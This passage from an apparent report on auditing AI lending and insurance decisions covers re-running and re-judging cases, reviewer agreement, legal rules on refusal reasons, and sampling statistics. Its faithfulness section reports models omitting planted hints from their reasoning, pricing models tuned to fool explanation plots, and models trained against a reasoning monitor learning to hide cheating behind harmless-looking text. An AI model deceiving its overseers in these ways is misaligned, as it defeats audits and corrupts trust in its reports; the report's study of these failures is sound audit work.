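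When the provider had followed the specification, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method detected a model compressed to 4-bit precision almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled results from different processors, the standard score could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.0 from 1.1 on one of the three models.

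A lending model that answers only "refuse" produces far too few tokens for this test. The auditor would have to pool many decisions, which would show whether the lender ran the model it claims to run but reveal little about any one applicant. A second version of the method compares compact fingerprints of the model's internal activity and needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression, but the lender has to save the fingerprints when it makes the decision. The fingerprints also show only that the text is consistent with the model's calculations, so someone could write a refusal by hand, run it through the model, and save a valid fingerprint.

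### A refusal that recurs in seven runs out of ten

Suppose the auditor re-runs the refused application ten times with everything on the list held constant, and the system refuses it seven times and approves it three times.

A refusal is a common output for this file, so this result does not show that the log is false. It also does not show that the refusal was wrong. The recorded debts are 46% of recorded income, so under the criterion "refuse if recorded debts exceed 43% of recorded income", the seven refusals are right and the three approvals are wrong. The original decision complied, but the system does not apply the rule reliably. If the criteria also require identical files to get identical answers, the system fails that requirement.

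The split may also mean the policy is vague. For the seasonal worker, whose ratio is 46% using average income and 35% using this month's, the system might be using a different income from run to run. The auditor could specify in the instructions which income to use and run the file ten more times. If all ten runs agree, the ambiguity was probably the cause.

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the refusal rate. Seven refusals out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%. Even ten matching runs would not prove that the system is consistent, because a system that refuses 90% of the time would produce ten refusals in a row about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The auditor should set the number of runs beforehand and report them all, so that a lender could not keep re-running the decision until it got the answer it wanted.

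A perfect re-run proves that the record is accurate, but not that the decision was right. If the log holds an outdated income of 4,000, the system will refuse the applicant on every re-run. For a simple decision, a match is weak evidence even that the record is accurate, because an older version of the software would probably refuse at 46% too.

### Changing one step and running it again

An auditor learns more from re-running a decision when they change one input. If the lender's system refuses at an income of 4,000 and approves at 4,600 in every run, the income figure made the difference. The auditor still needs the payslip to know which figure is true.

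*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automates this approach for teams of AI agents that have failed a task. It divides the log into separate attempts at the task and identifies a possible mistake in each one. It then edits the plan or an instruction at that point, keeps everything before it, and lets the agents continue. It tries each edit three times. It counts the proposed mistake as validated if at least two runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents follow the edit in at least two runs but get little or no further.

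On two sets of web and research tasks from the Who&When benchmark of failed runs, 17.6% of the edited runs succeeded, compared with 27.5% on an easier set and 49% on mathematics problems. For between 29% and 67% of the proposed mistakes on the web and research tasks, the test was inconclusive, often because the agents could not carry out the edit. In one case the new instruction was to jump to the bottom of a web page, but the browsing agent had no tool for that and scrolled down a single screen.

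Ma and colleagues also reviewed 29 of the benchmark's human labels, which name the step where each run went wrong, and judged 14 of them uncertain. In nine of those cases the agents had made several separate attempts, each with its own possible mistake. In five, two agents shared the blame. In seven, Ma and colleagues found no clear error at the labelled step. (Some cases had more than one problem.)

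Ma and colleagues found that several different edits could each make the same failed run succeed, so a log may not contain a single cause for the auditor to find. A successful edit identifies one sufficient repair, but not necessarily the original fault. An edit can also appear to work by chance. A run that would succeed 30% of the time without an edit has a 22% chance of succeeding at least twice in three tries. An auditor should therefore also re-run the unedited case for comparison.

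These tests need records that many systems do not keep. Ma and colleagues could not use the benchmark's published logs, because the messages alone were not enough to restart a run. They had to run the tasks again and save the state at each step.

### Having qualified people decide again

Re-judging can catch errors that a re-run repeats. Reviewers with the right expertise decide the case themselves from the full file and the written criteria, without seeing the system's answer. The auditor also needs a rule for settling disagreements and a measure of how often reviewers agree.

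A US government review of health insurers is a good model for most of this. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurers that provide Medicare benefits for a fixed payment per patient, so they can profit from refusing care. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examines denials that 15 of the largest of these insurers issued in the first week of June 2019.

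HHS OIG randomly sampled 500 of about 283,000 denials. The sample had 250 refusals to approve care in advance (prior authorisation) and 250 refusals to pay for care already given. HHS OIG excluded 70 ineligible cases, such as duplicate claims, which left 247 prior authorisation denials and 183 payment denials. Experts in medical billing used a written protocol to check each case against the coverage rules. In 162 cases, a physician chosen to suit the type of service also judged whether the patient needed the care. If the physician judged the care necessary or wanted advice, a panel of three physicians discussed the case. HHS OIG counted the care as necessary only if the panel agreed by consensus that it was.

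| Type of denial | Cases reviewed | Estimated share that met the rules | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prior authorisation | 247 | 13.3% | 8.9% to 19.3% |
| Payment | 183 | 18.1% | 11.7% to 26.8% |

In one case, an insurer refused a walker costing about $112 to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome. Its internal rules allowed one walking aid every five years, and the patient already had a cane. Medicare's rules had no such limit, and physicians found that the patient could not walk safely with only a cane. If software had applied the insurer's rule, every re-run would have produced the same refusal.

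The review covered denials by insurers, whether they came from staff or software, so its rates are not error rates for AI. A similar review of AI decisions would have to record what part the AI played in each case.

Its design also differs from ideal re-judging. The reviewers saw the insurers' reasons for each denial and depended on the files the insurers supplied. Removing the reasons would not have made the review blind, because every case in the sample was a denial. To hide the original decisions, an auditor has to mix in approvals, which also makes it possible to find wrong approvals. HHS OIG had an expert independently repeat some of the reviews, but its account of the methods doesn't report how often the expert agreed with the first review.

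The insurers' trade group, AHIP, objected that the findings were misleading. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022), it pointed out that insurers had approved 95% of prior authorisation requests in 2018. Together, the two figures suggest that insurers wrongly refused roughly 0.7% of all requests (5% × 13.3%). That is a fair figure for the programme as a whole, but it does not refute the finding that about one in eight refusals were for care that Medicare would probably have covered.

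HHS OIG also did not conclude that all of those refusals were violations. Medicare's manual barred insurers from using criteria "more restrictive" than its own, but the guidance was too vague for reviewers to tell whether, for example, an insurer could require an X-ray before a CT scan. So even when reviewers found that a patient qualified under Medicare's rules, they could not always tell whether the insurer had broken those rules.

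### When reviewers disagree

An obvious objection to re-judging is that experts disagree with each other, so their verdict is no gold standard. Even a small rate of human error can distort the result when wrong decisions are rare. Suppose 5% of a lender's refusals are wrong, and a reviewer misjudges 10% of cases of either kind. The reviewer will call 14% of the refusals wrong:

0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14

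More than two thirds of those refusals would be correct. If the auditor counts a refusal as wrong only when two reviewers independently say so, the total falls to 5%, and about one in five of those refusals would still be correct. HHS OIG similarly let one physician uphold a denial but required a panel to overturn one on medical grounds. That rule is more likely to have made its estimates too low than too high.

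The calculation assumes that reviewers make unrelated mistakes. Reviewers who trained at the same lender may have learned the same habits. A panel may also follow its most senior member, so each reviewer should write down a verdict before any discussion.

The auditor should also report agreement in a way that allows for luck. Suppose two reviewers examine 100 refusals. They both call 80 correct and 6 wrong, and they split on the other 14, seven each way. They agree on 86%, which sounds high. But each calls 87% of the refusals correct, so two people handing out verdicts at random in those proportions would agree about 77% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of what was possible:

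κ = (0.86 − 0.77) / (1 − 0.77) ≈ 0.4

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these reviewers are much less consistent than the 86% suggests.

Agreement between two gradings matters most for the findings that the conclusion depends on. When Azarang had 30 software repositories graded twice, with the second grading done blind to the first, the two gradings matched on 23 repositories for one measure and 19 for another. But both identified the same five projects as fully meeting their claims, so that finding is more reliable than one would expect from the overall agreement.

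Re-judging is still useful when reviewers disagree. Some cases depend on a fact, such as the income on a payslip, and need little judgement. For the rest, the auditor can compare how often the system disagrees with the reviewers to how often they disagree with each other. If two loan officers disagree with each other on 14% of files, and the system disagrees with each of them on 15%, there is little evidence that it is worse than a loan officer. If it disagrees with each of them on 30%, the system itself probably has a problem.

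Disagreement among reviewers can itself be a finding. If three qualified people disagree about whether an owner took "reasonable care" of a bicycle, the insurer cannot defend refusing the claim by saying the answer was obvious. The auditor should report the case as contested, and the insurer should clarify the criterion.

### AI models as reviewers

Language models can review far more cases than people can, and they are good at some parts of the work. When the records were well organised, the model in *Reliable Before Profitable* found every piece of evidence it was asked for, but finding evidence is much easier than judging a decision.

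Judgement is less reliable. In Shen and colleagues' 2026 tests on coding agents, models from different families agreed on which step was faulty in only 37% of cases. Finding the faulty step in a long log is harder than deciding whether a loan met a written rule, so agreement on loans might well be higher, but a lender would have to measure it.

Poor human labels can make AI reviewers look worse than they are. When Ma and colleagues separated the Who&When labels they trusted from those they doubted, GPT-5 matched 53% of the trusted labels and 7% of the doubtful ones, while GPT-4o matched 44% and 24%. Anyone testing an AI reviewer should first check how closely qualified people agree on the test cases.

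The numerical problem described earlier also affects AI reviewers. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that using language models as judges relies on the same prompt always giving the same output, which is not true even at temperature zero. The auditor should record the reviewer's configuration and run the reviewer several times on each case. Repeated runs will not expose a bias that appears in every run, and a reviewer built on the same model as the lending system may make the same mistakes. Using a different model is safer, though two different models can still make the same mistake.

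The practical arrangement is to have a model read every file and people re-judge the refusals it flags, along with a random sample of those it passes. If people checked only the flagged cases, they would catch the model's false alarms but not the wrong refusals it had passed.

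## Whether a system's stated reasons count as evidence

Many AI systems supply a reason with each decision. If those reasons were reliable, an auditor could read them instead of spending time re-running and re-judging decisions. Suppose a lender's system refuses an applicant and gives "low income" as the reason. How strongly that reason counts as evidence depends first on how the lender produced it.

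### Three ways to produce a reason

The stated reason could come from a feature-importance score, a number that a separate program calculates for each input after the decision. One widely used method, Shapley values, starts from a baseline applicant, switches the inputs one at a time to the real applicant's values, and averages each input's effect over every possible order. Say the system puts the baseline applicant's risk of default at 10%. Switching only the income raises the risk to 20%, switching only the debts raises it to 15%, and switching both raises it to 40%. Income adds 10 points if it is switched first and 25 if it is switched second, an average of 17.5. Debts add 5 or 20, an average of 12.5. Together the averages account for the full 30-point rise, and income ranks as the main reason. A different baseline applicant could give a different ranking.

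The lender could instead give a language model the file and the decision and ask it to write an explanation. The model would produce plausible text, but nothing ensures that the text reflects the calculation behind the refusal. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. Part of the calculation worked like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying, and did not mention the lookup.

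Many models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each token depends on the ones before it, so this text can influence the decision, while an explanation written afterwards cannot. But a model may be going to refuse a request regardless of what it writes first.

### How a pricing model can look neutral

A company can game importance tools, which look objective because they are calculations. Huang and Hooker studied partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average prediction varies with one input. To plot the effect of age in a car insurance model, the tool sets every customer's age to 20 and averages the predictions, then does the same for 21, and so on. This creates unrealistic customers, such as a 20-year-old with decades of driving history.

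Someone can therefore alter the model so that it behaves differently only for these improbable customers. The plot then appears to show that age has no effect, even though the predictions for real customers hardly change. Huang and Hooker recommend treating such plots as "signals, not proof" and checking the model's actual outputs for real groups of customers. Their work shows that this manipulation is possible but gives little evidence of how often it happens. Shapley values can have a similar weakness, because switching one input at a time can also create an applicant unlike any real one.

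### What it means for a reason to be faithful

Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason reflects what produced the decision. Barez and colleagues set four conditions for reasoning text to be faithful. Its steps must make a difference to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on them, the text must include every important cause, and the reasoning must be sound. The text doesn't have to describe every internal calculation.

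A system can reason badly and still report its reasoning accurately, so an accurate report doesn't show that the reasoning was sound. If a lending model misreads an income of 4,600 as 460 and writes that it refused the loan because the income was 460, its stated reason is faithful even though the refusal is wrong.

### The hint test

Researchers usually test whether a model's reasoning text is faithful by planting a cause for its answer and checking whether the text mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) did this with 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and 498 multiple-choice questions from academic tests.

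1. The model answers a question with no hint.
2. It answers again with a hint pointing to a particular wrong answer, for instance that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
3. If the answer changes to B, the tester counts the hint as having influenced the model.
4. The tester checks whether the reasoning text acknowledges the hint.

Five kinds of written hint changed 10,276 answers. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases, but the rate varied widely between kinds of hint.

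| What the hint tells the model | Share of changed answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
| --- | --- |
| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% |
| A tag in the question gives this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The rate also varied from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with little relation to the size of the model.

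Which text the lender keeps also matters. By a rougher count of keywords, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A lender that saves only the final answers would lose most of these admissions.

The test has some weaknesses. Young ran each question only once without a hint, and models can give different answers to the same question even at temperature zero, so some answers probably changed by chance. The hints were also blunter than those in an earlier study by Yanda Chen and colleagues, which may be one reason DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in the earlier one. The test also covers only planted hints, so a model that always admits to them could still leave out other causes of its answers.

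### Why the rate depends on who is counting

Another reason for the gap between 39% and 74.8% is that the two studies used different methods to judge acknowledgement. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) graded the same 10,276 cases with three classifiers.

| Classifier | All hints | Expert hint only | One model, Qwen3.5-27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search for set phrases, such as "the professor suggested" | 74.4% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
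| The same search, then a vote by three models on the cases it missed | 82.6% | 97.3% | 98.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, asked whether the hint was a reason for the answer | 69.7% | 53.9% | 68.3% |

Suppose a model's reasoning text reads, "The professor suggested B, but after careful analysis I also arrive at B." The phrase search counts this as faithful because the text mentions the professor. Claude Sonnet 4 counts it as unfaithful because the text presents the answer as the model's own work. For the expert hint, the second classifier accepted 883 cases that Claude Sonnet 4 rejected, while Claude Sonnet 4 accepted only two that the second classifier rejected. The ranking of the 12 models also depends on the classifier. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first on the second classifier and seventh on the third.

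Young considers both readings defensible and has no human labels to choose between them. For an audit, the stricter reading seems closer to what faithfulness means. All of these answers had changed to match the hint, so "I also arrive at B" is probably a false account of why the model chose B. A bare mention of the hint is still useful because it shows the auditor which factor to test. An auditor who reports a faithfulness rate should state the exact criterion the classifier applied and ideally report a second classifier's result.

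### Reading the text does not show which steps mattered

All three classifiers only read the text. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured what each step of the reasoning did. They stopped a model just before a step, let it continue 50 times, and recorded how often it reached its original answer. They then did the same from just after the step:

A = Q − V

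V is the share of continuations from before the step that reach the original answer, Q is the share from after it, and A is the step's importance. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first remark made no difference. The second looks almost the same, but it uncovered a sign error in one point's position and raised the share from about 52% to 94%.

Most of the tests used small Qwen3 models on 180 mathematics problems. Du and colleagues called a step consequential if it very probably shifted the share by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of steps qualified for the smallest model in its ordinary mode. Judge models that read the text beat chance at finding these steps, but the best of them scored about a ninth of the highest score possible given the noise in the measurements.

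Models trained specifically to rate the importance of steps did better when the final answer was wrong. Of the 0.5% of steps they rated most important, 55% to 60% were consequential, compared with only 8% to 16% when the final answer was right. An auditor reading a sensible-looking refusal would therefore struggle to tell which sentence decided it.

Du and colleagues also gave the smallest model 100 stories about personal conflicts, with and without a cue that the story's author had done nothing wrong. The model gave the answer the cue suggested 95% of the time with the cue and 37% without it. The share of responses with any consequential step fell from 58% to 15% when the cue was added, so in most of the cued responses the answer was more or less settled before the reasoning began.

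A step can be essential to a decision and still score zero. A refusal may depend on working out that 1,840 / 4,000 is 46%, but if the model does that calculation correctly every time, the step changes nothing and scores zero. The models were also small, and larger ones may behave differently. Still, responses to easier problems contained fewer consequential steps, and many loan applications are easy problems.

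### Testing a refusal blamed on low income

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose checking a model's description of its own behaviour against what it does on other inputs. If a system's stated reason for a refusal is low income, then a higher income should lead to approval.

Suppose the applicant has a recorded income of 4,000, debts of 1,840 and one year of credit history. The auditor raises the income to 6,000, which lowers the debt ratio to 31%, keeps everything else the same, and runs the file 20 times. The auditor then tries other changes. The table shows invented results for three systems that all gave "low income" as the reason.

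| Change to the file | Refusals in 20 runs: system A | System B | System C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Income of 6,000 | 1 | 19 | 19 |
| Address in another district | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Six years of credit history | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Income of 6,000 and six years of history | 0 | 19 | 1 |

System A's stated reason was faithful, but System B's was not, because the address decided the case and the income hardly mattered. In System C, the lender gave a real reason, low income, but left out another, the short history. Each was enough for a refusal, so raising the income alone changes almost nothing, which can make the stated reason look false.

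An auditor who had changed only the income could not have told systems B and C apart. To find out whether a stated reason is complete, the auditor also has to test factors it does not mention, particularly forbidden ones. Nobody can test every factor, so the auditor has to choose those likely to have affected the decision.

The size and realism of a change matter too. An income of 4,200 would still leave the ratio at 43.8%, so a refusal would prove nothing. If the auditor edits the income field but leaves a payslip for 4,000 in the file, the system may refuse because the two figures conflict.

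Auditors can also edit the reasoning text. In an example from Barez and colleagues, deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" did not stop a model from giving 12 as the square root of 144. This suggests that the step was not needed, perhaps because the model had memorised the answer. If an edit does change the answer, the result is harder to interpret, since the model may behave oddly just because the edited text is unlike anything it would write.

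### Why imperfect reasoning text is still useful

Some researchers trust reasoning text too much. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods, and it classified 217 as having central claims that depend on the text being faithful. Unreliable text can still be informative, though, and Barez and colleagues recommend that people keep using it for monitoring.

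Suppose the applicant's address improperly influences 50 of a lender's 1,000 refusals. The system's stated reasoning mentions the address in 70% of those 50, and in 2% of the other 950 for innocent reasons. An auditor who searches the reasoning for the address finds 35 + 19 = 54 refusals. The address improperly influenced about 65% of these, compared with 5% of all refusals. It also influenced 15 of the 946 refusals that the search missed, so when the reasoning doesn't mention the address, the risk falls from 5% to 1.6%.

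Stated reasons may be stronger evidence on hard tasks, because a model that needs intermediate steps to reach an answer has to write them somewhere, which makes it harder to hide what it is doing. Barez and colleagues cite work in which reasoning text revealed that models were cheating on their training tasks. This argument is weaker for a simple loan decision, where the model may not need written steps.

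The 70% in the example could also fall sharply. When researchers made a model's training rewards depend partly on a monitor that read its reasoning text, the model learned to write harmless-looking text and kept cheating. An auditor should therefore ask whether the lender rewarded or penalized its model during training for what the reasoning text said. If so, reasoning that never mentions the address is very weak evidence that the address played no part in the decision.

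### What the law asks for

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, require US lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the rule that a lender can't simply cite its internal standards or a failing score. Under the official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short.

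Lenders still have a duty to give reasons for refusing credit, but the CFPB has withdrawn its guidance on how that duty applies to AI. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists a 2022 circular on refusals by complex algorithms, withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The CFPB withdrew a 2023 circular at the same time, according to Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025). In that circular, the CFPB had warned that lenders using AI often could not rely on the checklist of reasons in its sample forms, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023) explains. In April 2026 the CFPB also removed the "effects test" for discrimination from Regulation B, but CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* still lists notices of refusal among the regulation's topics.

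From 1 January 2027, Colorado will also require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). This would be more useful than a reason to the applicant with the stale income, because the figure of 4,000 would reveal the error and the word "income" would not. The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026).

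In the EU, the main ruling is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), issued by the Court of Justice on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles such a customer to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a complex formula is not enough, but telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result may be. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. National courts must follow this interpretation of the GDPR.

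Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that rely on certain high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring. It is uncertain whether anyone can use this right yet. The Act's general start date, 2 August 2026, has passed, but the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and the right depends on the same high-risk category.

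### A lawful reason can still mislead

A US lender breaks the rule if it names a factor its system did not use, but a lawful reason can still mislead people about what decided the case. The CFPB's commentary accepts two methods for choosing reasons from a credit score. One picks the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who just passed, and the other picks those on which the applicant fell furthest below everyone who applied. The invented scorecard below has a pass mark of 90.

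| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 20 | 28 | 30 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 29 | 42 |
| Late payments | 30 | 34 | 38 |
| Total | 75 | 91 | 110 |

The applicant's largest gap is in income (8 points) when compared with those who just passed, and in credit history (17 points) when compared with everyone. If the lender gives one main reason, either would be acceptable. But if income can earn at most 34 points, even the highest income would bring the applicant only to 89, so "income" fails the counterfactual test. An average credit history would have brought the total to 92, which is a pass. An applicant who was told the reason was income could get a much better job, apply again and still be refused.

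A scorecard has a known list of factors, but a language model may read the whole file, including the address and the employer's name, and nobody can say with confidence which parts it used. A notice that cites income looks the same whether or not income decided the case. Article 86 leaves a similar gap, since a lender might accurately describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision without identifying the factor that decided it. The EU court's suggestion about different data is easier to audit. If a lender tells an applicant "with an income of 4,600 we would have approved the loan", an auditor can test that claim by running the file with that income.

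### What weight an auditor can give a reason

A system's stated reason is a claim to be tested, and its value as evidence depends on the criterion. If a lender may refuse only people whose current debts exceed 43% of their income, an auditor can check a refusal against records of the applicant's debts and income, and the stated reason adds almost nothing. The reason matters more if the criterion forbids any use of the applicant's address. An auditor who finds the address mentioned in the reasoning text has good grounds to look closer. But the system may use the address without mentioning it, so the auditor still has to change the address and check whether the decision changes.

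If the criterion requires the stated reasons to be accurate, as Regulation B does, those reasons cannot serve as proof of their own accuracy. The auditor needs the original file and system configuration to test them. If the lender has kept neither, the reasons provide about as much evidence as a manager's signed assurance, which XRB does not accept as sufficient on its own.

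## Testing many decisions with samples and statistics

Re-running and re-judging can show whether one applicant got the right answer, but some criteria can only be checked across several decisions. An auditor needs many decisions to judge whether a lender keeps its wrong refusals below 1% or treats men and women equally, and at least two, on the same or similar files, to judge whether it decides consistently.

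Consistency is the easiest to measure. Suppose an auditor runs 200 old applications through the lender's system twice, and 6 get a different answer the second time. The best estimate is that 3% of files would flip, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.4% to 6.4%. (If auditors drew many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share.)

### Choosing which decisions to check

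A consistent system can still be wrong, and people have to re-judge its decisions to find out how often. Most auditors cannot re-judge 10,000 cases, so they take a sample. In a simple random sample of loan refusals, every refusal has the same chance of selection. The precision of the estimate depends far more on the size of the sample than on the size of the population. A random sample of 400 refusals gives almost the same precision for a lender with ten million refusals as for one with 100,000.

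Small groups are a problem for simple random sampling. If 1,000 of the lender's 10,000 refusals went to seasonal workers, a random sample of 300 would include only about 30 of them. In a stratified sample, the auditor draws from each group separately, say 150 seasonal workers and 150 other applicants. Suppose reviewers find 15 wrong refusals among the seasonal workers (10%) and 3 among the others (2%). The auditor then has to weight the two rates by the real sizes of the groups:

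0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%

Pooling the sample without weights would give 18 / 300 = 6%, more than twice the right figure. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, a 2026 article by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues on how litigants check AI that searches for evidence, recommends simple random samples for most purposes. It recommends stratifying only when there is a specific reason to expect the groups to differ, as there is with seasonal income.

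The lender might offer its complaints file instead, since staff have already investigated those cases. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 refusals are wrong, and that 20% of the wrongly refused applicants complain, compared with 2% of the rest. The file then holds 254 complaints, of which 60, or 24%, are justified, although the true error rate is 3%. Dividing the justified complaints by all refusals gives 0.6%, which is too low. An applicant who never sees the income figure has no reason to complain about it, so the file could miss stale incomes altogether, and appeals have the same bias.

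Complaints are a good way to learn what to look for in an audit. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) cites a test by Dai and colleagues that uses incoming reports to check, in real time, whether a system harms particular demographic groups. This is difficult because some groups may report harm more readily than others.

### What a sample with no errors proves

Suppose an auditor checks n random refusals and all of them are correct. If the true error rate is p, each refusal has a chance of 1 − p of being correct, and all n are correct with probability (1 − p)^n. The auditor can rule out any error rate that would make such a clean sample very unlikely, by convention less than 5%. The highest rate that remains possible satisfies

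(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large samples the bound is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With an error-free sample of 100 decisions, the auditor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%. To support a rate below 1% with the same confidence, the auditor needs at least 299 error-free decisions.

This assumes that the reviewers catch every error. If they catch only 90%, the same clean sample supports a limit of 1.1%.

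Good systems also often fail this test. A lender with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would make no errors in 299 decisions only 22% of the time. Failing doesn't show that the true rate is above 1%, since one error in 299 is a rate of 0.3%. If the plan allows for one error, the auditor needs 473 decisions to support the same claim. The auditor has to choose between the two plans in advance. Extending the sample from 299 to 473 after finding an error gives the lender a second chance to pass, so the confidence falls below 95%.

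### Gaps between groups

A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Under the four-fifths rule in the US Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice puts the group at a disadvantage. The table applies the rule to two invented employers.

| | Small employer | Large employer |
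| --- | --- | --- |
| Selected from group A | 48 of 80 (60%) | 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) |
| Selected from group B | 12 of 30 (40%) | 4,500 of 10,000 (45%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Four-fifths rule | Fails | Passes |
| z | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| Significant at the 5% level | No | Yes |
| 95% interval for the gap | −1 to 41 points | 3.6 to 6.4 points |

The z score compares the gap with the variation one would expect from chance:

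z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. For the small employer, p is 60 / 110 = 0.545 and z is 0.20 / 0.107 ≈ 1.9, which is below the usual 5% threshold of 1.96.

The impact ratio measures how large the gap is, and z measures how surprising it would be if both groups had the same chance of selection. The small employer's gap is large but could be luck. Three more selections from group B would have raised the ratio to 0.83, enough to pass the rule. At the large employer, luck is a very unlikely explanation, and 500 more people from group B would have been selected if the group had matched group A's rate. Under the regulation, a smaller gap like this can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. The interval in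 the last row shows both how large the gap is and whether luck could plausibly explain it, so an auditor should report it alongside the ratio. None of these figures shows why the gap exists.

The simulations in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* confirm that the rule alone often raises false alarms when the underlying groups don't differ. Adding a significance test removed many of these false alarms.

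The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If an insurer pays 98% of one group's claims and 95% of another's, the ratio of payment rates is 0.97, which is close to equal. But the insurer refuses 5% of the second group's claims and 2% of the first's, a refusal rate two and a half times as high. Where refusals are rare, the auditor should report both ratios.

Raghavan and Kim, in the *Georgetown Law Technology Review*, see a problem with developers using these tests as a target while building a model, since courts apply them after the fact to decide whether a practice deserves further scrutiny. A developer could tune a hiring model until its ratio on last year's applicants reached 0.81 without checking whether its scores had anything to do with the job.

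The legal standing of the four-fifths rule is now in doubt. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, and its *Title VII and AI* (2023) explained how adverse impact might apply to AI hiring tools. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines containing the rule rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The Office of Personnel Management then removed references to the guidelines from its rules for federal hiring. The EEOC's plan to rescind the guidelines went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC projected final action in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, without changing how other agencies use the guidelines.

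Employers still have reasons to calculate impact ratios. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) warns that the DOJ opinion does not free employers to stop monitoring hiring tools, and New York City's Local Law 144 requires impact ratios.

### Estimating what the system missed

Some systems, such as software that flags suspicious payments, search for cases rather than decide them. An auditor needs to know how many cases these systems missed. US litigants have worked on this problem for over a decade. They may have to search millions of documents for those relevant to a lawsuit, and they use AI to discard most of the documents unread.

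An elusion test takes a random sample of the discarded documents and counts the relevant ones. Suppose a search finds 9,000 relevant documents and discards 100,000 others. Reviewers read 1,500 of the discards and find 15 that are relevant, or 1%. That suggests about 1,000 missed documents in the whole pile. Recall, the share of all relevant documents that the search found, is then

9,000 / (9,000 + 1,000) = 90%

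The 95% interval for the 1% estimate runs from about 0.6% to 1.6%, or 600 to 1,600 missed documents, so recall is between roughly 85% and 94%.

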